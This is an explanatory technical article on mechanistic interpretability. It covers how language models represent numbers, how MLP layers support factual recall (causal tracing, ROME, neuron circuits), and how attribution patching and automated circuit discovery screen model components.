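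The transplant shows that the pretrained embeddings contain something useful for addition, but not that the waves help. The benefit could come from other structure in the embeddings, such as the way they group numbers by size. A more specific test would transplant embeddings with the fast waves filtered out. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its unembedding, so the transplant probably gave the model pretrained weights for both input and output. The improvement may therefore come partly from reading out answers better.

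Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of the same method in models they had not fine-tuned. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, the figure was 100%. This fits a model that gets the remainder right and the size wrong, but it is weak evidence, since forgetting a carry in column-by-column addition produces the same kind of error.

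### Larger models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. The models added numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The researchers described the residual stream at a number $a$ as a line combined with four circles:

$$h_a \approx C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

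The matrix $C$, fitted to the data, turns these nine values into a full residual vector. The paper calls the shape a helix because, as the number increases, its position moves along the line and around the circles.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, which combines a few waves and a line, the researchers ran the model on a sum such as 20 + 30 and replaced its vector for the first number with the helix's fitted vector for another number, such as 47. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer, 77 in this case, rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector for the new number. An approximation of the same size made by principal component analysis (PCA) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore preserves most of what GPT-J needs for addition. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the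 helix did worse than PCA, so the models' representation of numbers probably has other structure too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the work differently from Zhou and colleagues, with attention mostly moving the numbers and MLP layers doing most of the calculation, including the remainders. In their account of GPT-J, 11 of the 20 most important attention heads mainly carry the two numbers to the last position, and only four might help to compute the sum. MLP layers 14 to 18, counting from zero, then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

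Both findings may be correct for their own models, since Zhou and colleagues ran their filter test on a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. Their filters also target waves that are visible when the unembedding is applied directly to a layer's output. Patching measures a layer's effects through later layers too, so it is better suited to detecting the movement of numbers that a later layer will add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's MLP layers use trigonometric identities to add numbers, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they think Llama's gated MLP layers may be the reason.

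Other work suggests that wave-like number representations are common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are highly consistent across language models. It also fits probes, small models trained to read a number's value from its waves, at every layer of six models. A successful probe shows only that a layer contains the information, so it can't replace an intervention like Kantamneni and Tegmark's.

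### Waves that carry little usable information

Waves in an embedding matrix can also mean very little. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in a text collection, which involves no learning. The count probably has these peaks because people write round numbers more often than others.

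The researchers therefore asked a stricter question: can a linear probe read a number's remainder from its embedding? They proved that a peak is necessary for this but not sufficient. Their proof uses embeddings that consist of a single number:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor$$

Let $T = 2$ and $A = 1$, and embed the numbers from 0 to 5.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
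|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $B = 3$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In both rows, the average for odd numbers is exactly 1 above the average for even numbers, so the peak at period 2 is equally strong. In the first row, a cut at 0.5 separates odd from even. In the second, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut separates them. As the list of numbers grows, the best cut becomes hardly more accurate than guessing.

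Fu and colleagues saw the same difference in trained models. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers on about 10 billion tokens of web text, which they changed in various ways. They then tested how well a probe could read the last digit of each number from 0 to 999. Their score, Cohen's $\kappa$, is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy.

| Change to the training data | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
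|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most one number visible in each context | 45.0 |
| Context of only two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, at its usual frequency | About 0 |

The waves looked nearly the same in all five cases. Models appear to get the peaks from how often numbers occur, and to get the usable structure from the words and other numbers nearby. An LSTM, an older kind of network without a residual stream, had even stronger peaks at period 10 than the transformer but also scored around zero. Adding residual connections raised its score to 39.

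This weakens any argument that infers how a model adds directly from peaks in its embedding matrix. Fu et al. list Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. among those who drew conclusions from such peaks, but the criticism applies only to part of that work, because both teams also removed particular waves later in the network and measured how much worse the model performed. A failed linear probe also does not prove that a model can't use an embedding, since MLP layers are nonlinear and could in principle separate the alternating numbers.

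Fu and colleagues also found that these representations can develop without training on ordinary text. They trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, using tokens of up to three digits. The embeddings developed strong peaks and nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. With sums small enough to fit in a single token, the results depended on the optimiser and the random seed, and scores stayed near zero. Zhou and colleagues had trained their models on single-token sums, which may explain why they found no such waves without pretraining.

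The difference comes from carrying. To add 1,700 and 2,600, a model with three-digit tokens has to add 700 and 600, write 300 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, even though the whole task is ordinary addition. When the sum fits in a single token, the model never has to reduce it modulo 1,000.

### Under-trained tokens

An embedding matrix can also reveal a fault before anyone runs the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before training the model, and sometimes from different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's gets a row in the embedding matrix, but that row gets almost no training. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to the odd behaviour of these "glitch tokens" in a 2023 blog post named after one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo tried to detect them automatically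 in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

A token's embedding weights can help show whether it occurred in the training text. If a model has a separate embedding matrix, a token that never occurs in that text gets no gradient there, so its row keeps its random starting value, or shrinks if the developers apply weight decay to embeddings. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 100,000 steps would shrink the row to about 5% of its original length.

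A shared matrix like GPT-2's leaves a different trace. At every position, the model gives the unused token some small probability $p_t$, which is always too high because the token is never correct. If $\hat{r}$ is the normalised final residual vector and $\eta$ the learning rate, plain gradient descent changes the token's row $u_t$ by

$$\Delta u_t = -\eta\, p_t\, \hat{r}$$

Training pushes the rows of all unused tokens in the same directions, so these rows tend to end up close together. A researcher can start with rows that are certainly unused, such as the 47 that llm.c adds as padding, and look for real tokens nearby.

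An unusual embedding row suggests that the model may handle the token badly, but the researcher has to run the model to check, for instance by prompting it to repeat the token. But a circuit study would rarely find the fault at all, because its prompts normally consist of common words.

### Where the embedding ends

The embedding matrix is a clearly defined part of the model, but the processing that identifies a token continues after it. In GPT-2, multiplying a token's embedding by the unembedding matrix nearly always gives the highest score to that same token, because the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so the model has to transform the embedding before it is much use for predicting the next token.

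The first MLP layer seems to do much of this, which is why many researchers treat it as an extension of the embedding. It was the only MLP layer whose removal alone ruined GPT-2 small's name predictions, and informal tests suggest the pattern holds for GPT-2's performance more generally. These ablations show that later layers depend on the first MLP layer, but they don't show exactly what it adds.

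Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The helix preserved much more of the information needed for addition after the first block than at the output of the embedding matrix. They had chosen to study numbers after the first block because earlier work had found that block important for arithmetic. GPT-J has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so sharing one matrix for both can't be the only reason models process tokens further in the first block. The comparison covers the whole block, so it doesn't separate the effect of the MLP layer from that of attention.

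The extended embedding is still a lookup table in some architectures but not in others. GPT-2's first MLP layer reads the token's position and the first attention layer's output as well as the embedding, so its output can vary with context. Pythia models run attention and MLP layers in parallel and add no position vector, so their first MLP layer reads only the normalised embedding. Researchers could replace that layer with a second lookup table without changing the model's output.

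The embedding matrix has no single row for a word or number that spans several tokens. Gemma-2-9B, for example, splits numbers into single digits, so "108" becomes three tokens, and attention has to combine them to represent 108. Researchers call this *detokenisation* and usually place it in the early layers. It would explain the early phrase neurons that Elhage and colleagues found.

Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for probes that predict a multi-token number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10, in models with up to 671 billion parameters. The last digit alone determines these remainders, so the probes could score this well even if the model had not combined the number's tokens. Remainders after division by 3 would be a better test because they depend on every digit.

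"The embedding was left out" can therefore describe quite different studies. It may mean only that the researchers did not analyse the matrix $W_E$. If they start after GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, they also treat about 4.7 million MLP parameters, and whatever the first attention layer contributed, as part of the input. If they start after several blocks, the input may already include representations of whole words and the results of some computation. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by stating the exact layer at which their analysis begins.

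## MLP layers in factual recall

Researchers who treat a model's first few blocks as part of its input may leave much of its factual recall out of their analysis. Once GPT-2 XL has processed the last token of "The Space Needle", the residual stream at that position holds information that helps the model predict "Seattle". There is good evidence that MLP layers supply much of this information, but researchers know far less about how the neurons in those layers produce it.

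### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the internal activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably give a wrong answer.
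3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored activation at one position and layer.

The effect of an activation $h$ is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{effect}(h) = P_{\text{noisy},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual vector after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

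Meng and colleagues then restored the residual vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that position frozen at their noisy values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, because the outputs of the MLP layers above could not change in response. Restoring vectors from higher layers, after the middle MLP layers had already run, still had most of its effect. Freezing attention outputs did not make a similar difference.

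From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact.

Causal tracing can't test the details of this account. It copies a layer's whole output from one run to another, so it would give the same result however the neurons produced that output.

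### Editing a fact in one layer

To test whether MLP weights store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$. The key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of its name, averaged over several texts. The new value, $v_*$, is an output vector that would make the model predict a different city, such as Paris. ROME then changes the matrix:

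$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which patterns of neuron activation are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps the key $k_*$ to exactly $v_*$ and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, with $W = (2, 5)$, and $C$ is the identity matrix. The key (1, 0) returns 2. To make it return 7, ROME changes $W$ to (7, 5). The key (0, 1) still returns 5, but the key (0.8, 0.6), which is similar to the edited one, now returns 8.6 instead of 4.6. An edit can therefore also change the layer's output for other subjects that produce similar neuron activations.

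Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert 7,500 false facts. It nearly always made the false answer more likely than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For related subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on related subjects.

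ROME's edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. Their claim to understand how is too strong, because ROME uses the whole vector of neuron activations as a lookup key and doesn't interpret any of the individual neurons.

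### Whether the traced location predicts the best place to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found little relation between where causal tracing locates a fact in GPT-J and where the fact can be edited successfully, although the two should match if tracing finds where the model stores the fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success in inserting a false answer there. The correlation was close to zero at most layers and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J.

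The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Knowing where a particular fact appeared to be stored therefore barely helped predict how well an edit would work.

These percentages need some care because ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from its failures at that layer, which leaves little for causal tracing to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success, including paraphrases and related subjects. They also tried different editing goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing was most useful for forcing the right answer, the goal closest to causal tracing itself, but it still explained only about 3% more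 of the variation than the layer did.

The two sets of results are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. On average, tracing effects are strongest and edits work best in early to middle layers. But many individual facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing GPT-J, and edits within that range could still change them.

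Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some of them do. The residual stream is a sum, so a large change in one layer can outweigh what the others add. If three layers together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit to another layer that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" can make the model answer "Paris" without changing those three. The suggestion is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture about the middle layers, but it weakens their use of editing as confirmation, because a successful edit shows only that a layer can supply an answer, not that it supplied the original one. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing reveals where a model's activations carry factual information, which is a different question from where to edit.

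*Factual Association*, a page from the lab of Meng's co-author David Bau, summarises the criticism as showing that recall involves many parameters and layers. Hase and colleagues' editing results don't show this by themselves, but other work suggests the same. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer, so finding one place that matters doesn't rule out others.

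### An attempt to read the neurons

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain how a model's MLP layers store and recall facts in superposition. They studied a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B, using about 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

The team narrowed the lookup down to five early MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6 counting from zero. These layers take the combined tokens of an athlete's name and produce a vector from which a linear readout can identify the sport. A simplified model built from these five layers, with their pretrained weights, gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The team had located a working lookup but still had to explain how it worked.

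The lookup needs a nonlinear step, because adding up separate evidence from the first name and the surname cannot represent every combination. Suppose four invented athletes play these sports:

| | Jordan | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | Basketball | Baseball |
| David | Baseball | Basketball |

If each name adds a fixed amount to a "basketball" score, the two basketball players have the same total score as the two baseball players, since both totals include each name once. The basketball players therefore can't both score higher than both baseball players.

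The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect whole names. A neuron could receive 1 for "Michael", 1 for "Jordan" and a bias of −1, so that it activates only when both are present, and then add "basketball" to the residual stream. Neurons in all five layers could do this in parallel. The team rejected this hypothesis, partly because the layers depended on one another's outputs.

"Fact Finding" also considers a two-stage process for recalling an athlete's sport. Early neurons would scramble the combined tokens of the name so that similar names no longer had similar vectors, and later neurons would look up the sport from the scrambled vector. The study found some support for the scrambling but no complete account of the lookup. The paper reports that the work mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal, though it ruled out some simple explanations.

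"Fact Finding" ultimately recommends that researchers treat the early MLP layers as a lookup table whose output works like an embedding for a whole name. One reason is that the facts are arbitrary. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so there may be no rule to discover and no meaningful intermediate step. Even a perfect description of the neurons might amount to a long list of athletes and their sports.

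In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed MLP layers that store chosen facts. This can show how an MLP layer could store facts, but a trained model may use another method. Dugan and colleagues say it is still unclear how language models store facts.

### Superposition as a reason to skip neurons

Superposition makes it harder to identify which fact a neuron in an MLP layer stores, because each neuron can help store many facts. With 100 neurons and one neuron per fact, a layer could store 100 facts. If each fact instead activates a different combination of three neurons, there are 161,700 possible combinations. Any two facts share at most two neurons, so later layers can still tell them apart when the model recalls one at a time.

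A layer that stored 10,000 facts this way would use each neuron for an average of 300 facts. The texts that activate one neuron would be about unrelated subjects, such as athletes, cities and chemical elements.

Superposition is the usual justification for leaving out MLP activations and using SAE features or whole layers as the units of a circuit instead. The arbitrariness of facts is a separate problem. Undoing superposition might give researchers one direction for each athlete, but they would still have a lookup table of facts that follow no rule. When a task does follow a rule, researchers can find it by studying neurons, even if the computation is spread across several of them. Some neurons can also have a clear individual role, such as the entropy neurons in GPT-2's last layer.

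### The greater-than circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a task with a rule: GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last few MLP layers then raise the probability of later years.

Hanna and colleagues traced part of the comparison to individual neurons in one of these late layers. Different neurons favoured different ranges of years, and their combined output favoured years after the start year.

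A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose four neurons have thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each is active when the start year is below its threshold, and adds 1 to the logit of every year from the threshold upwards. For a war that began in 1732, the neurons at 40, 60 and 80 are active:

| End year | 1725 | 1745 | 1765 | 1785 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the logit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

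Each neuron is easy to describe, but no single neuron compares the two years. With only four thresholds, 1735 gets no boost even though it is a valid answer, so a more precise comparison needs more neurons.

An attention head could in principle roughly compare years without any MLP layer. Its output table has an entry for each pair of tokens, so a head that attends to "32" could directly raise the logits of all later years. Only experiments on GPT-2 small could show that the model uses MLP layers instead.

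A study limited to attention heads would have missed this step. As with name prediction, a circuit made only of heads could still have scored well on faithfulness if the researchers had left the MLP layers running. The circuit for this task depends heavily on those layers, so Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* uses it to test transcoders, which are more readable substitutes for MLP layers.

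### Circuits made of neurons

The greater-than task is small, with 100 possible two-digit years. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested neurons more widely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Their benchmark was subject-verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They estimated each unit's effect on the difference between the logits of the two verbs, kept the units with the largest effects, and replaced each of the others with its average value.

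Researchers found that earlier comparisons had often put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP layer's output instead of its activations. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the entries of the output vector. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which allows a single neuron to have a distinct role. The neuron's output weights then spread its effect over all 4,096 entries of the output vector, so one active neuron can look like thousands of active units to a researcher who records only the output.

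SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits until Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked neurons. Their method, RelP, multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit difference, calculated with the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of the MLP nonlinearity frozen. Llama's gated MLP layers multiply two numbers together, and without a correction each number would be credited with the whole product. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the credit would total 12 instead of 6, so RelP halves the gradient. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so the freezing affects only the ranking.

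With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour that depended on MLP activations. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and Arora and colleagues counted each neuron separately at each token position. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were also comparable to SAE circuits.

The test covered only MLP neurons and left the attention layers running, so the 200 neurons can replace the other MLP neurons on these sentences, but they cannot replace the whole model.

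Arora and colleagues also traced circuits in the chat version of the model for other tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 50 | 257 in the circuit for Dallas, of which the researchers selected 23 to study |
| Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 | 10,000 | At least one closely tied to each possible last digit of the answer |
| Opposites of words in nine languages | 54 | Hundreds tied to the language, tens to the word's meaning |

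Answering the question about Dallas requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the top answer in the Dallas example. On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single neuron from the group for naming capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

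This is a clear advance on treating each MLP layer as a single unit. Arora and colleagues identified neurons that matter when the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas. But they didn't explain how the model's weights store the states of thousands of other cities, the problem the *Fact Finding* team also failed to solve.

Small circuits don't disprove superposition, because a model could use only 200 neurons for verb agreement and also use each of them for hundreds of other things. One of the top neurons for verb agreement responds to the English word "it" in one direction and to various Russian nouns and pronouns in the other.

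The results weaken the case for ruling out neurons because of superposition without trying them. On these tasks, neurons gave circuits about as small as SAE features did, with no extra network to train and no reconstruction error. Researchers still have to make sense of a few hundred neurons at a time, and automatic descriptions don't always help. For example, one neuron strongly tied to sums ending in 7 has a description about the format of years. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, because these were active on every dataset and seemed to carry no task-specific information.

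### Automatic grouping of neurons

Two papers from later in 2026 automate sorting neurons into groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron by how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. A program groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models then write and score a label for each group.

Researchers tested labels on the state capitals task by using them to predict which input tokens would drive a group. Labels from people and language models did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The language model's labels were better at predicting a group's effects on the output (0.81 versus 0.65). The program keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate labels, which may give it an advantage in this comparison. Researchers still choose the number of groups themselves.

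Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method, giving a language model descriptions of the features or neurons and asking it to group them. On a similar task with capitals, the language model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 prompts. The human effort needed to study neurons was another practical reason for leaving them out, and these methods reduce it. A plausible label still needs a causal test, such as suppressing the group and checking that the answer changes as we would expect from the label.

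### What an MLP layer's output can show

Researchers who record an MLP layer's output without examining its neurons can still make causal claims. They can say that restoring the output at a given position helps the model give the right answer, or that replacing it makes the right answer less likely. They can also measure which logits the output raises directly, as long as they account for the final normalisation.

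Patching an MLP layer's whole output does not show what procedure produced it. Two layers could give identical outputs for every start year from 00 to 99 even if one used neurons with thresholds, like those in the simplified example, and the other had memorised a separate list of valid end years for each start year. Patching whole outputs between prompts with these start years would give the same results for both layers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ablate individual neurons, study the weights, or try inputs outside the usual range.

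The layer's output also doesn't show whether the layer uses the same neurons for other facts, or what would happen if someone edited its weights. A study of the athlete task that recorded only the outputs of layers 2 to 6 could therefore claim that these layers turn a name into a sport, but it would need evidence from the neurons themselves to claim that particular neurons recognise particular athletes.

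## Attribution patching: screening every component before studying a few

A language model has far too many neurons for researchers to study each one closely, so they usually shortlist the components that matter most for one behaviour and study only those. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, can produce the shortlist. But each test needs its own run, called a forward pass, so dividing the model into more components means running it more times.

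The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" takes up 15 positions in GPT-2 small, counting a marker at the start. Testing each component separately at each position would take this many forward passes for one pair of prompts:

| Component | Number in the model | Forward passes for 15 positions |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 12 | 180 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 2,160 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 552,960 |

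Researchers can test every head and MLP layer in a model this small. Testing every neuron is much less practical, especially because researchers usually average over many prompt pairs, and 100 pairs would take 55 million passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large DeepMind model.

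### Estimating every effect from three passes

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a way to estimate all these effects at once. Let $f(a)$ be the metric, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", when a researcher sets one component's activation to $a$ and lets the rest of the model respond. If the activation is $a_1$ on the first prompt and $a_2$ on the second, the true effect of the patch is $f(a_2) - f(a_1)$. A Taylor expansion around $a_1$ gives

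$$f(a_2) - f(a_1) = (a_2 - a_1)\cdot\nabla f(a_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_2-a_1)^\top H\,(a_2-a_1) + \dots$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_2 - a_1)\cdot\nabla f(a_1)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 0.4. The estimated effect of the patch is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6.

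One forward pass on each prompt gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ for every component. A single backward pass then calculates the gradients, which measure how sensitive the metric is to every activation, by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the metric towards the input. Every patch changes the same original run, so all the estimates use the same gradients, and each needs only a few more multiplications.

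A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four. Nanda estimates that patching every head of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions would take 30,000 times as much compute.

The researcher can then test the highest-scoring components with real activation patching. Checking the top 1,000 neuron positions in GPT-2 small would bring the total to about 1,004 forward passes, less than 0.2% of the compute needed to test them all. These checks reveal which components scored too high. Giving an important component too low a score is a more serious error, because the researcher never tests that component and so doesn't discover the mistake.

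### Coarse-to-fine search

Researchers can also save computation by testing large parts of the model first. For GPT-2 small, the search might go like this:

1. Patch each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers at all positions together, which takes 24 runs.
2. Keep the four most important attention layers and the two most important MLP layers. Test their 48 heads and 6,144 neurons one at a time.
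3. Take the 50 heads and neurons with the largest effects and test each at the 15 positions separately, which takes 750 runs.

This search takes 6,966 runs in total, about 1.3% of the number needed to test every neuron at every position. But it can discard a layer that contains important components. If one head raises the logit difference by 1.5 and another in the same layer lowers it by 1.4, patching the whole layer changes it by only about 0.1. In GPT-2 small, for example, the eleventh block contains both a Name Mover head, which promotes the correct name, and a Negative Name Mover head, which suppresses it.

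Attribution patching also has this problem if researchers look only at layer scores, since a layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. But the same three passes also give each head's score, so researchers can add up the absolute values instead. The layer with the two heads above would then score 2.9. Effects can also cancel between prompts, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

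Kramár and colleagues also tried searches that don't use the model's layer structure. One divides the components into random groups, patches each group as a whole, and splits the groups with the largest effects into three smaller ones. If only one of GPT-2 small's 552,960 neuron positions had any effect, this search could find it in about 36 runs. In practice, many components have some effect, and a random group can contain effects that cancel each other out.

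### Searching for connections

A circuit consists of connections as well as components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for them with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher first chooses the prompts, the metric and the components to use as nodes. ACDC then starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each connection, or edge, it replaces the information that passes along it with information from a second prompt. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the circuit so far and $H'$ the circuit without the edge. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

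$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five component types in their circuit.

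The number of edges depends on what the graph takes as nodes. Each attention head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, and each MLP layer has one input. Each of these inputs, like the final output, can receive information from the embedding and from every earlier head and MLP layer, which gives 32,491 edges. This graph treats each MLP layer as one node, and it has no node for normalisation because normalisation is part of how a head or MLP layer reads its input. If every neuron were a node, there would be 623 million edges between neurons in different MLP layers alone.

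ACDC needs a separate test for each edge it considers. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), used gradients to score all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The method is called edge attribution patching. If $u$ is the earlier component and $v$ the later one, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (\text{change in } u\text{'s output}) \cdot (\text{gradient of the metric at } v\text{'s input})$$

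Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. They can't use KL divergence from the original model as the metric, because it is zero before any patch and never negative. The original run is therefore at a minimum, where all the gradients, and so all the scores, are zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

### Judging the search algorithms

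Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC mainly by whether it recovered circuits that other researchers had described. Syed and colleagues report that edge attribution patching did better than all the automated methods available in 2023. Testing a method against a known circuit requires that the circuit was described correctly. If the researchers who described it missed an important edge, an algorithm that finds that edge gets a lower score.

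Small transformers compiled from known programs avoid this problem, because the program determines the correct circuit. ACDC did poorly on two of these when it replaced activations with those from other prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Its results can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges can carry the same information, ACDC may remove whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other. A single run therefore gives one possible circuit and doesn't show that the discarded edges were unimportant.

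Kramár and colleagues instead compared attribution scores with the results of activation patching on the same components, so their test doesn't depend on earlier circuits. It shows how well the scores estimate those results, but it has any flaws that activation patching has.

### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient gives the slope at one point, so it can be misleading if the slope changes between the two prompts. Attention weights are especially prone to this, because they level off near 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives "France" an attention score 6 points above the combined score of all other positions, and a patch lowers this to −1:

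| | Attention weight on "France" |
|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.998 |
| After the patch | 0.269 |
| True change | −0.729 |
| Change estimated from the gradient | −0.017 |

The slope at the starting point is nearly zero, so the estimate misses about 98% of the change. Attribution patching could leave this head's query or key off the shortlist even though the patch redirects most of its attention.

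Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. For all the queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. Integrated gradients are a more general remedy. They average the slope at several points between the two runs, though each extra point requires more passes. In the example above, using five evenly spaced points gives an estimated change of −0.737. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to edge attribution patching to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

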